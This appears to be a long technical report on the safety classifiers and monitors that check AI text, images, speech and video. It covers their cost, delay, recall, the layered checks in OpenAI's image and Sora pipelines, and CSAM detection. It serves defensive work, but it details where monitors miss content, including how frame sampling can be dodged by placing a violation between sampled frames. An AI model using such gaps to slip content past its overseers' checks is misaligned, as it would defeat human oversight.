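A topic is easier to recognise than an attack, and a question about viruses is still about biology when it is part of a jailbreak. But a topic filter also sends harmless questions on the topic to the second model, so its cost depends on how often users discuss that topic. Biology might be a few per cent of traffic on a general chatbot, but it could be 90% on a service for biologists. At 90%, if the first stage cost 0.33 times as much as the second model, the total would be 1.23 times the cost of running the second model on everything.

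OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user gets the answer without waiting for the check, and the system can still intervene if the verdict is "unsafe". This reduces the delay but not the compute used. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. At 16%, safety reasoning adds about 19% to the compute used for everything else (16 / 84).

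The 16% figure is a peak. OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter policies and more computation for Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. The figure also covers a tool that writes out its reasoning and applies to more than one subject, so it compares poorly with Anthropic's figures, which cover weapons-related classifiers and leave out the protected model.

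### One-word verdicts and written reasoning

A language model can process all its input tokens in one pass, but it generates output one token at a time, and each token after the first takes another pass. A classifier that answers only "allow" or "block" therefore needs one pass, while one that first writes 300 tokens of reasoning needs about 300 more.

Uber's classifier, the general-purpose model Qwen3-30B-A3B, returns a single token, so it spends nearly all its time processing the input. About 93% of the input tokens are instructions and policy text repeated at the start of every request. Prompt caching lets the system reuse the computation for this part, so with a 4,000-token input, the model would have to process only about 280 new tokens.

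*SingGuard* describes two quicker alternatives to the classifier's slow mode, in which it reasons through the rules. Fast mode returns only a label and the name of the rule. Hybrid mode starts with the label alone and calculates its confidence from the probabilities of the two possible words:

s = p(chosen label) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

If "safe" has a probability of 0.72 and "unsafe" has 0.08, the confidence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. The model stops there if the operator's threshold is 0.85 but continues with slow reasoning if it is 0.95.

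| Mode | Seconds per sample | Accuracy with changed rules | F1 on text responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.43 | 0.7195 | 0.8770 |
| Hybrid | 0.67 | 0.7383 | 0.8756 |
| Slow | 7.28 | 0.7415 | 0.8696 |

Ant Group made these measurements itself and doesn't state the hardware or the input length. Slow mode takes 17 times as long as fast mode. It scores about two points higher when the rules have changed and slightly lower on ordinary text responses, so running it on every message would be hard to justify on accuracy alone. An operator might still want it for audits, because hybrid mode's confident verdicts don't include the rule.

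Hybrid mode gets most of the gain with an average delay of 0.67 seconds. If reasoning takes its usual 7.28 seconds and a quick verdict takes at most 0.43, then roughly 4% to 9% of samples must have gone on to reasoning. Most users would therefore wait less than half a second, but a few would wait more than seven. The method also relies on the model's confidence, which *SingGuard* warns may be unreliable on unfamiliar content.

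*RealGuard* (2026) tries to keep the benefit of reasoning by having the model carry out the steps in its internal activations instead of writing them out. Its developers report times of 27, 49 and 57 ms for versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is 12.6 to 15.7 times faster than GuardReasoner, a classifier that writes its reasoning as text.

Ant Group found that checking each rule separately is more reliable, but it also takes time. SingGuard can check many rules in parallel by placing the content first and all the rules after it. An attention mask, which controls what text the model can use at each position, lets each rule's section use the content but not the other rules. With 1,000 tokens of content and 30 rules of 50 tokens each, separate checks would process 30 × 1,050 = 31,500 tokens, while the combined check would process 2,500. In Ant Group's test with 30 rules, the method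 made the two-billion-parameter version more than five times faster on inputs with images.

A model can reuse stored computation only for the start of its input, because its activations at each token depend on everything before it, so the order of the policy and the content determines which can be reused. Uber puts the policy first and reuses that computation across users, which suits short messages and a long, stable policy. Ant Group puts the content first and reuses that computation across rules, which suits long documents or images and many short rules.

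### Delays measured in 2026

Averages can hide long waits, so engineers also report percentiles. 90% of checks finish within the P90 time, and 99% finish within the P99 time. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) converts each prompt into a list of numbers and classifies it with simple statistical methods. On a Tesla T4, an older Nvidia GPU, one version had a median time of 41 ms and a P99 of 326 ms. That P99 is only a rough estimate because the test used 100 prompts, so it depends on the slowest one or two.

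Two other papers report different kinds of delay. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) gives the average time a family of small prompt classifiers takes to process one input. *ADTGuard* (2026) measures the delay a streaming check adds to each generated token. That delay is 2.3 ms, which adds up to about 2.4 seconds over a response of 1,024 tokens.

All the figures in this table come from the developers of the systems:

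| Source | Hardware and input | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | One accelerator, inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, 5 to 50 requests a second | Median 19–25 ms, P90 57–61 ms, P99 77–104 ms |
| *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* | H100, test prompts one at a time | Average 8–15 ms |
| *COGNIT-Guard* | Ascend 910C, one prompt at a time | Average 46 ms |
| *Reflex-Guard* | Tesla T4, one prompt at a time | Median 41 ms, P99 326 ms |
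| Lenin and colleagues | H100, 512 tokens already processed | 22–24 ms for each step of one token |
| *ADTGuard* | One GPU, 1,000-token prompt, one response at a time | 2.3 ms added per token |

Readers can't use the table to rank the classifiers, because the hardware, inputs and quantities measured all differ. Even figures for the same system can be far apart. *RealGuard*'s speed comparison implies that GuardReasoner takes at least 340 ms per input, while *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* lists it at 26 to 36 ms, a figure from GuardReasoner's developers. The lower figure may be an average over a batch, which would make it a measure of cost rather than delay.

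Uber's figures are the most useful for planning because they include percentiles and show the effect of load. The company's target is a P90 below 100 ms for each check, which it met throughout the test. The P99 rose above 100 ms at 30 requests a second. The measurements exclude network and application time, and each interaction needs two checks. If slow checks occur independently, 19% of interactions will include at least one check from the slowest tenth (1 − 0.9²).

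Uber's tests also show that a smaller model isn't always faster. When Uber was choosing a model, Qwen3-30B-A3B had a median delay of 95 ms, compared with 170 ms for Qwen3-8B. The larger model has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, while Qwen3-8B uses all of its 8 billion. The fastest candidate, Qwen2.5-3B, took 81 ms but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. In a later load test, the chosen model's median was 19 to 25 ms, so how an operator runs a model can affect delay as much as which model it picks.

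Uber couldn't consistently get a verdict within 100 ms from models it reached through OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, because of network and serving overhead. Current guard models, which have 1 to 9 billion parameters, are slower still without a GPU, taking on the order of seconds according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026). An operator with neither a GPU nor a much smaller classifier would have to check most messages after release.

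## Checking images

Image services can hold a generated image until a policy model has checked it, so they mostly avoid having to judge unfinished output. People already wait several seconds for an image and are unlikely to notice a short check at the end. The harder problem is working out what an image shows and what the user plans to do with it.

### Uploads, generated images and combinations

A service may need to check the images that users upload, the images that its own model generates, and combinations of images and text. A classifier that does one of these jobs well may do another badly.

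Users upload images for a chatbot to describe or a generator to edit. The service does not control what these images contain, and some may be illegal to possess. When the service generates an image, it can check the prompt first, but, as with text, the harm may appear only in the result.

An image and its text can also be harmful together when each is harmless alone. For example, a user might upload a portrait of a politician and write, "Put this man in handcuffs outside a police station." The portrait is harmless, and the text would be too if the man were an actor who needed a film poster. But with both, the user is requesting a fake news photo of a real person's arrest. A photo of a bleach bottle with the caption "Your next drink" is another example.

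A system that checks the image and the text separately, and acts only if one of them fails, will miss both examples. *Shieldstral* uses the same logic to label some of its training data. For images that come with text, the developers ask whether the image is unsafe, whether the text is unsafe, and whether the combination is unsafe. The answer to the last question follows from the other two:

combined label = "unsafe" if the image is unsafe or the text is unsafe, otherwise "safe"

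The bleach photo and its caption are each safe, so this rule labels the pair "safe". A classifier can't learn from samples built this way to recognise harm that exists only in the combination, and it might learn to ignore such harm. Operators who need to catch these cases shouldn't assume that every classifier that accepts both images and text can do so.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the company's free moderation model, which also accepts text and images. The model returns a flag and a score for each category of harm and, where relevant, the type of input that triggered the category. A developer can then trace a flag to the image or the text, but this information doesn't show whether the model would catch the bleach example.

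### OpenAI's checks for ChatGPT Images

ChatGPT Images is OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes checks at three points:

1. Before generation, text classifiers assess the request, and the service refuses it if they find a violation.
2. When a request reaches the generator, a reasoning monitor checks all the text and images that go into it. If any of them violates the policy, the generator doesn't run.
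3. The same monitor checks the finished image and blocks it if it violates the policy.

The monitor is multimodal, which means that it can process both text and images.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, dated September 2026, describes two changes. A language model now checks the request against the policy before generation, instead of the special-purpose text classifiers used in version 2.0. OpenAI also added a check that analyzes the uploaded image and the prompt together to catch malicious edits, which should help with cases like the fake arrest. The published results don't show how much either change contributed.

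Images can also contain written instructions, which a classifier that reads only the text of a conversation would miss. OpenAI tested its image generator with prompts for images, such as infographics, that might help a novice make biological toxins or other dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert found a few of the results accurate enough to possibly help. OpenAI therefore wrote a version of its biology policy for images, and the monitor applies it to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. On a test set of 772 images, the monitor's recall and precision were comparable to those of the company's live checks on text.

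For version 2.5, OpenAI had the generator answer questions from the company's existing biology and cybersecurity tests by drawing an image showing its working and a final answer. The results stayed below the company's thresholds for high risk, but OpenAI kept the biology checks as a precaution.

### What each layer catches

To measure these checks on version 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce violating images and generated 3,112 images from them. It labeled each image by the consensus of ten judgments from a grading model. By that standard, 685 images (22.0%) violated the policy.

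OpenAI then worked out which of those 685 each layer would have caught. The prompt layer judges the request, and the image layer is the reasoning monitor. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Image layer catches it | Image layer misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt layer catches it | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| Prompt layer misses it | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| Total | 598 | 87 | 685 |

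OpenAI reports five measures, each as a share of the 685 violating images:

- Caught by the image layer: 598 / 685 = 87.3%.
- Caught by the prompt layer: 529 / 685 = 77.2%.
- Added by the prompt layer, which counts images that it catches and the image layer misses: 60 / 685 = 8.8%.
- Caught by either layer, which is the recall of the whole system: (598 + 60) / 685 = 96.1%.
- Missed by both layers: 27 / 685 = 3.9%.

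The 8.8% figure understates the prompt layer's usefulness, because the image layer had left only 87 images to catch. The prompt layer caught 60 of them, or 69%, not far below its 77.2% on all violating images. If the two layers' mistakes were unrelated, both would have missed about 20 images (685 × 12.7% × 22.8%), and they actually missed 27. The overlap is small, probably because the prompt layer checks the words of the request and the image layer can check the image itself. In contrast, OpenAI's two cybersecurity checks on GPT-5.6 mostly missed the same things.

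The prompt layer also saves computation, because in live use the requests behind 529 of these images would never have reached the generator.

OpenAI ran the same test on thinking mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before it produces an image. Too few of the first 3,112 images violated the policy for a measurement, so OpenAI repeated the prompts to get more violating images.

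| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Added by the prompt layer | 8.8% | 10.6% |
| Caught by either layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both layers | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

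Judging by recall alone, thinking mode looks much less safe, because the checks miss 12.5% of its violating images instead of 3.9%. But the share of all images that would reach the user is almost the same in both modes:

share shown = share that violate × share of those missed

This gives 22.0% × 3.9% = 0.86% for standard mode and 6.7% × 12.5% = 0.84% for thinking mode, which matches the table apart from rounding. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe image, so it produces fewer violating images. The ones it still produces are presumably harder to recognise, which would explain the lower recall.

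OpenAI reports that 99.1% of the images in standard mode were either harmless or caught. A system that blocked every image would score 100% on this measure. The grader judged 2,427 of the images to be harmless, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of those the checks would have blocked. The test also depends on the grader, since an image that both the grader and the monitor wrongly accept doesn't count as a miss.

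### Versions 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6

Version 2.5 comes as two models, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI compared both with version 2.0 on one set of adversarial prompts:

| Model | Safe image | Unsafe result blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Version 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Version 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

Both new models showed fewer unsafe images than version 2.0, but neither difference is statistically significant, so the test doesn't establish that version 2.5 lets fewer through. The increase in safe images is significant for both models. The evidence is therefore stronger that the generators' output improved than that the checks did.

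OpenAI wrote the test prompts to cause violations and warns that they don't represent normal traffic, so these percentages don't measure how often ordinary use produces unsafe images. If one request in 1,000 on some service resembled these prompts, then at Sunburst's rate users would see about 11 unsafe images from such requests for every million requests overall (1,000,000 / 1,000 × 1.09%). The real number could be higher or lower, and the test doesn't cover ordinary prompts that produce a violating image by accident.

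The result also varies between tests. In April, 0.87% of the images version 2.0 produced in standard mode were violations that both layers missed, but in the September comparison the rate for version 2.0 was 1.64%. The prompts, the grading or the safeguards may have changed between the two tests.

Results differ more between subjects than between versions. On sexual prompts, Sunburst produced a safe image 10.4% of the time, and the system blocked the result 89.1% of the time and showed an unsafe image 0.52% of the time. On prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, those figures were 86.9%, 10.2% and 2.86%. If every blocked result was unsafe, the checks caught more than 99% of the unsafe sexual images but only 78% of the unsafe images about wrongdoing. Nudity is usually visible in an image, while a diagram or a document may be harmful only because of what someone can do with it.

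Some of the results by subject rest on very few images. For extremism, the share of unsafe images shown fell from 2.56% in version 2.0 to zero in both 2.5 models, but these percentages are consistent with a test of just 39 prompts, in which version 2.0 showed one unsafe image.

OpenAI has since released version 2.6, which has a separate system card on the company's *Deployment safety* page. The figures for version 2.5 therefore no longer describe OpenAI's newest image generator.

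### Training data for images

Developers have much less data for training image classifiers than text classifiers. *Shieldstral* notes that public datasets for image moderation are fewer, smaller and narrower in the harms they cover. Mistral used a language model to rewrite harmless sentences into violating ones, but it couldn't create unsafe images the same way.

Mistral's developers first added images from datasets built for general image recognition. Nearly all of these are harmless, so they supply many examples in which the classifier should find no violation. The developers then made more samples by changing the questions instead of the images. A language model wrote about 2,000 questions covering 14 kinds of visual harm, grouped under sexual content, violence, hate and illegal content. About 30% of the questions ask whether an image is free of a particular harm.

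Two invented images show how one image becomes several samples:

| Image | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A cook cutting meat with a large knife | "Does this image show violence against a person?" | No |
| The same image | "Is this image safe from violence?" | Yes |
| Two men in a fist fight | "Does this image show violence against a person?" | Yes |
| The same image | "Does this image show someone using a weapon?" | No |

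The last question asks about a closely related harm, like the sibling questions that Mistral used for text.

Some of these pairs will have wrong answers, because the original label was wrong or the language model invented something. Another model therefore scores how well each image fits its question, and the developers discard pairs with low scores. Violating samples are rare, so the developers filter them less strictly than the plentiful harmless ones. This leaves 4.5 million samples, about a tenth as many as Mistral got from public text datasets.

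New questions help the classifier separate one kind of harm from another, but they don't add new images. If the original datasets contain no examples of a certain kind of violating image, the training set won't either. The list of 14 visual harms is also much shorter than Mistral's list of 73 narrow text categories. Mistral's test with unfamiliar categories contained only text, so it doesn't show how well Shieldstral applies a new rule to an image.

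### Scores on image benchmarks

*Shieldstral* reports an average F1 of 83.8% on three benchmarks with images. OmniGuard, a classifier with more than twice as many parameters, came second with 77.6%. If its precision and recall were equal, Shieldstral would miss about one unsafe item in six, and about one in six of its flags would be wrong.

Shieldstral scored highest on two of the three benchmarks, VLGuard and UnsafeBench. On the third, LlavaGuard, the seven-billion-parameter LlavaGuard classifier scored highest, at 81.4%. It presumably had an advantage because it learned a policy close to the one used to label the benchmark. Some of the LlavaGuard benchmark's images were no longer available, so Mistral calculated every model's score on the remaining images.

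The average is also a poor measure of how well classifiers catch harmful combinations of image and text, since only VLGuard supplies a prompt with each image. Llama Guard 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 did worse on the benchmarks without text, which Mistral attributes to the models' focus on conversations. Operators checking uploaded photos could reasonably choose a different classifier from operators checking questions about photos.

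### Child sexual abuse material

Checks for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) work under different conditions from other image checks, because possessing these images is a crime in most of the world. Companies use two methods to find them, which *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes as complementary.

Hash matching compares an image's digital fingerprint, called a hash, with the hashes of images that people have verified as abusive. A match is therefore strong evidence of abuse. A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or compresses an image, so altered copies can still match. Classification estimates whether an image contains abuse, even if nobody has seen the image before.

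ROOST, which makes free safety software for online services, explains in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that classifiers are necessary because a new image won't match any stored hash. Hash matching can find known images among uploads, but it will seldom find anything in an image generator's output, since nearly all of it is new.

In 2025, OpenAI used hash matching to detect known child sexual abuse images and a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to detect new ones, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new material. Of the classifiers that platforms disclose using, Thorn's and Google's are by far the most common.

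OpenAI released its own classifier in November 2026, free to organisations that it approves. ROOST says applicants must be able to review flagged images and report abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that collects such reports. The classifier also has a separate signal for material that may be AI-generated. This could help investigators decide where to look first for a real child who needs help, although a generated image can also depict a real child.

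Developers can't use Mistral's data collection methods for this classifier because they can't download a public dataset of child sexual abuse images or legally have a model generate them. Rodriguez and colleagues report that OpenAI worked with NCMEC to train and test the classifier on images from past cases, under controlled access. Outside researchers therefore can't simply obtain the test set and repeat the measurements.

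The law also restricts red-teaming, because a successful attack on an image generator could create an illegal image. Runway, which makes image and video generators, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it limits its testing to "the extent legally permissible". OpenAI tells developers never to submit suspected CSAM to its general moderation model and directs approved organisations to the dedicated classifier.

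OpenAI (2026) released the classifier with a model card, a document that describes how it works and how well it performs. ROOST calls the card the first for any CSAM classifier. In a test on images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Precision would therefore roughly double. If the old tool had flagged 1,000 images, 200 of them abusive, its precision would be 20%. The new one would flag 520 and find the same 200, or 38%. Reviewers would have far fewer images to check, but the comparison doesn't show how many abusive images both tools miss.

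Newsroom America also gives results from three early users, and each measures something different. At fal, which hosts generative models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, a measure of precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases with drawings or animations that sexualise children, a measure of recall. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a figure that also depends on the company's rules for banning users.

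The most troubling result is that the main signal caught 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% of those in the other racial groups, as Rodriguez and colleagues report. The tags are estimates, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. Even so, the gap is too large to ignore, and an average for all children would hide it. Other companies' classifiers may have the same fault, but their developers haven't published the figures.

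According to ROOST, OpenAI also acknowledges that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and that it hasn't been tested on video. Because abusive images are much rarer in real traffic than in a prepared test set, an operator should measure precision on its own service before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, image services in the European Union have also had a specific legal reason to run such checks. An amendment to the EU's AI Act bans AI tools that make fake nude images of people (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated CSAM (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

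Without safeguards, a general image editor could do the same thing as a nudification app. Hash matching wouldn't help, because the upload is usually an ordinary photo of a clothed person and the result is a new image. The operator has to judge the photo together with the request, check the finished image, or both. A classifier can't tell from a photo whether the person in it agreed to the edit, so an operator may have to refuse sexual edits of any real person.

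## Checking speech and video

An image service can pause briefly to check a finished picture, but the same pause would be awkward in a live voice conversation. Without the pause, the user may hear harmful words before the check finishes. A video service can wait longer, but a ten-second clip at 30 frames a second contains 300 images and often a soundtrack, so checking everything takes a lot of computation.

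### Transcripts and sound

An operator can check speech by transcribing it and passing the text to a text classifier, or by giving the recording to a classifier that accepts audio. Transcription is easier because it works with any text classifier and lets the operator use the same policy for typed and spoken conversations.

However, a transcript omits most of what a recording contains besides the words. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a classifier for text, images, video and audio, mentions hostile tone, urgency and background sounds. "I know where you live" could be a threat or a joke, depending on how the speaker says it. A transcript also doesn't show whose voice it is. If a fraudster clones a finance director's voice to request a payment, the transcript could be identical to that of a genuine call. Transcription can also introduce errors, and mistaking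 "can't" for "can" may reverse a sentence's meaning.

In 2024, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* listed speaker identification and unauthorised voice generation among the risks of a model that could process and produce speech. Both depend on the voice itself, so checking only the transcript would do little to prevent them.

### Delay in live conversation

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes how transcription slowed the company's first voice product. The original ChatGPT Voice used one model to transcribe the user's speech, a second to write a reply, and a third to read it aloud. OpenAI calls the responses "slow and stilted". Its next system, Advanced Voice Mode, processed sound directly but had to wait for the user to stop speaking. GPT-Live, released in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time.

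Transcribing speech for a safety check delays when the system can intervene, but it doesn't have to delay the reply, because the check can run alongside the conversation. The table uses invented processing times and assumes that people speak 150 words a minute, or 2.5 words a second.

| Check | Time from a word to its verdict | Words spoken in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript: 500 ms to transcribe, 50 ms to classify | 0.55 s | 1.4 |
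| Sound in separate two-second pieces, 100 ms to classify | 0.1–2.1 s | 0.3–5.3 |
| Sound in overlapping two-second pieces, a new one every half second, 100 ms to classify | 0.1–0.6 s | 0.3–1.5 |

Classifying the sound directly avoids the transcription step but isn't necessarily faster, because the classifier needs enough sound to judge the tone and can't check a word at the start of a piece until the piece ends. Overlapping pieces shorten the wait, but in this example the classifier processes every second of sound four times.

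The assistant's own speech can be easier to check. If the service generates a reply as text before converting it to speech, a text classifier can check the words before anyone hears them. A model that produces speech directly may have no such text, but if it generates audio faster than the user's device plays it, the system can use the extra time to check upcoming audio before it plays.

### GPT-Live's checks

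OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on both the user's and the model's speech during the conversation. When they detect potentially unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the conversation. For biological and chemical risks, automated monitors can also end the call, and users who repeatedly abuse the service may get worse service.

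GPT-Live passes difficult questions to a text model, initially GPT-5.5, and that model's safeguards apply to the work. Much of the dangerous technical detail that GPT-Live could provide would presumably come from the text model, so OpenAI can check it as text.

The card doesn't specify whether the live checks use a transcript or the audio itself, and it doesn't give their recall, false positive rate or delay. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* also lists latency measurements among the details OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

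The card's published scores measure the voice model's own answers. On difficult prompts from real users, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for illicit behaviour, compared with 0.74 for Advanced Voice Mode, and 0.96 for self-harm, compared with 0.89. OpenAI built this test around cases that the older models had handled badly, which favours the new model. GPT-Live-1 scored lower on emotional reliance (0.82 compared with 0.88), but the difference isn't statistically significant.

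These scores may not reflect how the model responds to tone. In the test with real users' recordings, OpenAI transcribed the audio before generating the responses, so the model may have received only the words. In a second test, OpenAI wrote the prompts as text and converted them to speech, so any emotion in the voice was synthetic.

Red-teamers examined some areas that these tests leave out, including childlike voices, impersonation, speaker identification and altered audio. OpenAI found that the model already followed its policies on voice cloning and impersonation, but that sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm needed more work. The red-teamers worked with the outside checks switched off, so their results don't measure how well those checks work.

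OpenAI has since released GPT-Live-1.1, to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers on 15 October and to developers on 20 November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型*, 2026). OpenAI has published a separate system card for that version, so the July scores describe an older model.

### Sampling frames from a video

To save computation, a system can check a sample of a video's frames. If it takes r frames per second at regular intervals, and a violation lasts d seconds and starts at a random moment, the chance that at least one sampled frame shows the violation is:

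P = r × d, up to a maximum of 1

If a system samples video at one frame per second, a violation that lasts 0.3 seconds has a 30% chance of appearing in the sample. If the classifier recognises 90% of violating frames, the system catches 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of such violations. Sampling four frames per second would always include at least one violating frame, because the frames are only 0.25 seconds apart, but the classifier would have to process four times as many frames.

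Some systems take a fixed number of frames from each video instead. In their tests, Zhu, Liu and colleagues gave 16 evenly spaced frames to classifiers that accept only images. They trained GuardReasoner-Omni itself on one frame per second, up to 128 frames. The table shows how often each method would sample a 0.3-second violation, assuming that the 128 frames are evenly spaced in longer videos:

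| Sampling method | 10-second video | 2-minute video | 10-minute video |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame per second | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| One frame per second, at most 128 | 30% | 30% | 6.4% |
| 16 frames | 48% | 4% | 0.8% |

Sixteen frames may be enough for the short clips many generators make, but they would miss almost any brief violation in a long upload. The calculation assumes that the violation's timing is random. Someone who knows the sampling times could place the violation between them, so an operator might want to vary the times.

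Checking more frames creates more chances for a false alarm, as does scoring every token of a response. The test with 16 frames treated a video as harmful if the classifier flagged any frame. If each frame of a harmless video had an independent 2% chance of a false flag, the system would flag about 28% of harmless videos (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The real figure would probably be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and the classifier tends to treat them the same way. Requiring two flagged frames would reduce false alarms but miss a violation that appears in only one frame.

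Resolution also affects what a classifier can recognise. GuardReasoner-Omni limited each video frame to 50,176 pixels in training, the equivalent of a 224 × 224 square, but allowed still images up to 32 times as many. A caption or small weapon that is clear in a photograph may therefore be unrecognisable in a video frame.

### Actions that unfold over time

Some violations don't appear in any single frame. A frame of a hand holding a wallet over an open bag could come from a video of a theft or of someone returning lost property, and the frames before and after it show which. Zhu, Liu and colleagues give the example of a step-by-step tutorial on assembling a dangerous device, where the harm comes from the sequence. They argue that a classifier that judges frames one at a time can't detect such content.

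Their results suggest that this is less of a problem for ordinary violence. On UCF-Crime, a benchmark for detecting crimes and other abnormal events in video, the seven-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-Omni scored an F1 of 89.9%. SafeQwen2.5-VL, which judged 16 separate frames, scored 85.0%. Some of that difference may come from GuardReasoner-Omni's training data, which included samples from UCF-Crime. Llama Guard 4 scored only 8.2% with the same frame-by-frame method, so on this benchmark the choice of image classifier mattered far more than the ability to process frames as a sequence.

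One frame is often enough to recognise a fight, but it may not be enough to recognise a tutorial. An operator could test whether a classifier uses the order of events by giving it pairs of videos with the same frames in a different order, such as a clip of someone taking a wallet out of a bag and the same clip reversed, which appears to show them putting it back.

### The Sora 2 checks

OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 combined several kinds of check. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes the process at launch:

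1. Text and image classifiers check the prompt, including any uploaded image. If they flag it, the generator doesn't run.
2. The generator produces a video with sound.
3. Safety models check frames from the video, a transcript of its audio and a written description of the scene.
4. Classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a multimodal reasoning monitor can block the finished video before the user gets it.

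The scene description may help detect actions that unfold over time, because it can state that one person pushes another down the stairs even when no single frame shows this. Whether it helps depends on how the system produces the description, which the card doesn't explain. The card also doesn't specify how many frames the system checks.

To test the output checks, OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of Sora 2 without refusal training and graded the videos. It then measured how many unsafe videos the checks blocked and how many harmless ones they let through. The false positive rate in this table is 100% minus the second figure:

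| Category | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 3.80% |
| Nudity and sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion that violates the policy | 95.52% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 0.89% |

The checks missed about one violent video in 20 and one self-harm video in 333. The self-harm category also had the highest false positive rate, which is consistent with a lower threshold for flagging. A difference in threshold can't explain the results for sexual content, where the checks had lower rates of both misses and false positives when the video used a real person's likeness.

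Because OpenAI ran every prompt through the generator, these figures exclude the prompt check, and the whole system may have caught more. The prompts were adversarial, as in OpenAI's image tests, so the false positive rate on ordinary requests was presumably lower. The card doesn't show how much each check contributed, so we can't tell whether checking the transcript or the scene description caught anything that checking the frames missed.

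A video doesn't show whether the person in it gave consent, so OpenAI added product rules. At launch, Sora blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a likeness-sharing feature, and it didn't accept uploaded videos. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes a looser rule from March 2026 that let users upload photos of family and friends after confirming that they had those people's consent. OpenAI applied stricter checks to the resulting videos.

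In March, Sora was still checking video frames and transcripts of generated speech. It also blocked attempts to generate music that imitates living artists or existing works, which a speech transcript wouldn't reveal. OpenAI acknowledged that "perfect protections are difficult" for audio. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, so its figures show how one large service used to work.

### Classifiers for all four media

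Sora's checks used several models, but two research teams have each trained a single classifier for text, images, video and audio. The first was OmniGuard (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, *OMNIGUARD*, 2025), which came second to Shieldstral in Mistral's image comparison. GuardReasoner-Omni followed in 2026. Both come in three- and seven-billion-parameter versions and build on Qwen2.5-Omni, a general-purpose model from Alibaba that accepts all four media.

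| | OmniGuard | GuardReasoner-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Training samples | More than 210,000 | 181,000 |
| Combined inputs in training | Text with images | Text with images, video or audio |
| Training stages | Supervised training | Supervised training, then reinforcement learning |
| Output | A label, the categories violated and an explanation | Reasoning, then separate labels for the prompt and the response |

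OmniGuard was trained on existing datasets with safety labels. Larger models wrote an explanation for each label: gpt-oss-120b for text, Qwen3-VL-235B for images and video, and Kimi-Audio-7B for audio. OmniGuard learned to produce the label, the categories and the explanation together.

Adding explanations to the training labels raised average F1 modestly, from 75.7% to 77.2% on text, from 79.8% to 81.4% on video and from 63.7% to 65.8% on audio. The audio explanations may have been the weakest, because Kimi-Audio is much smaller than the other two models and scored only 37.5% on one of the team's two audio tests. It received the correct label for each training sample but could still explain that label badly.

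Training with explanations made more difference when the harm came from a combination of media. Zhu, Wen and colleagues give the example of a video of police on patrol with the question "How to overcome obstacles", which together suggest a plan to evade the police. Training the original Qwen model only on labels made it less accurate on two benchmarks that combine text with video or audio, while training it with explanations made it more accurate.

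GuardReasoner-Omni's first stage is similar, but its developers also had another model review the reasoning and send faulty pieces back for correction. For the second stage, they ran the classifier eight times on each training sample and kept the samples it got right only some of the time. It had little to learn from samples it always got right, and it was unlikely to solve those it always got wrong.

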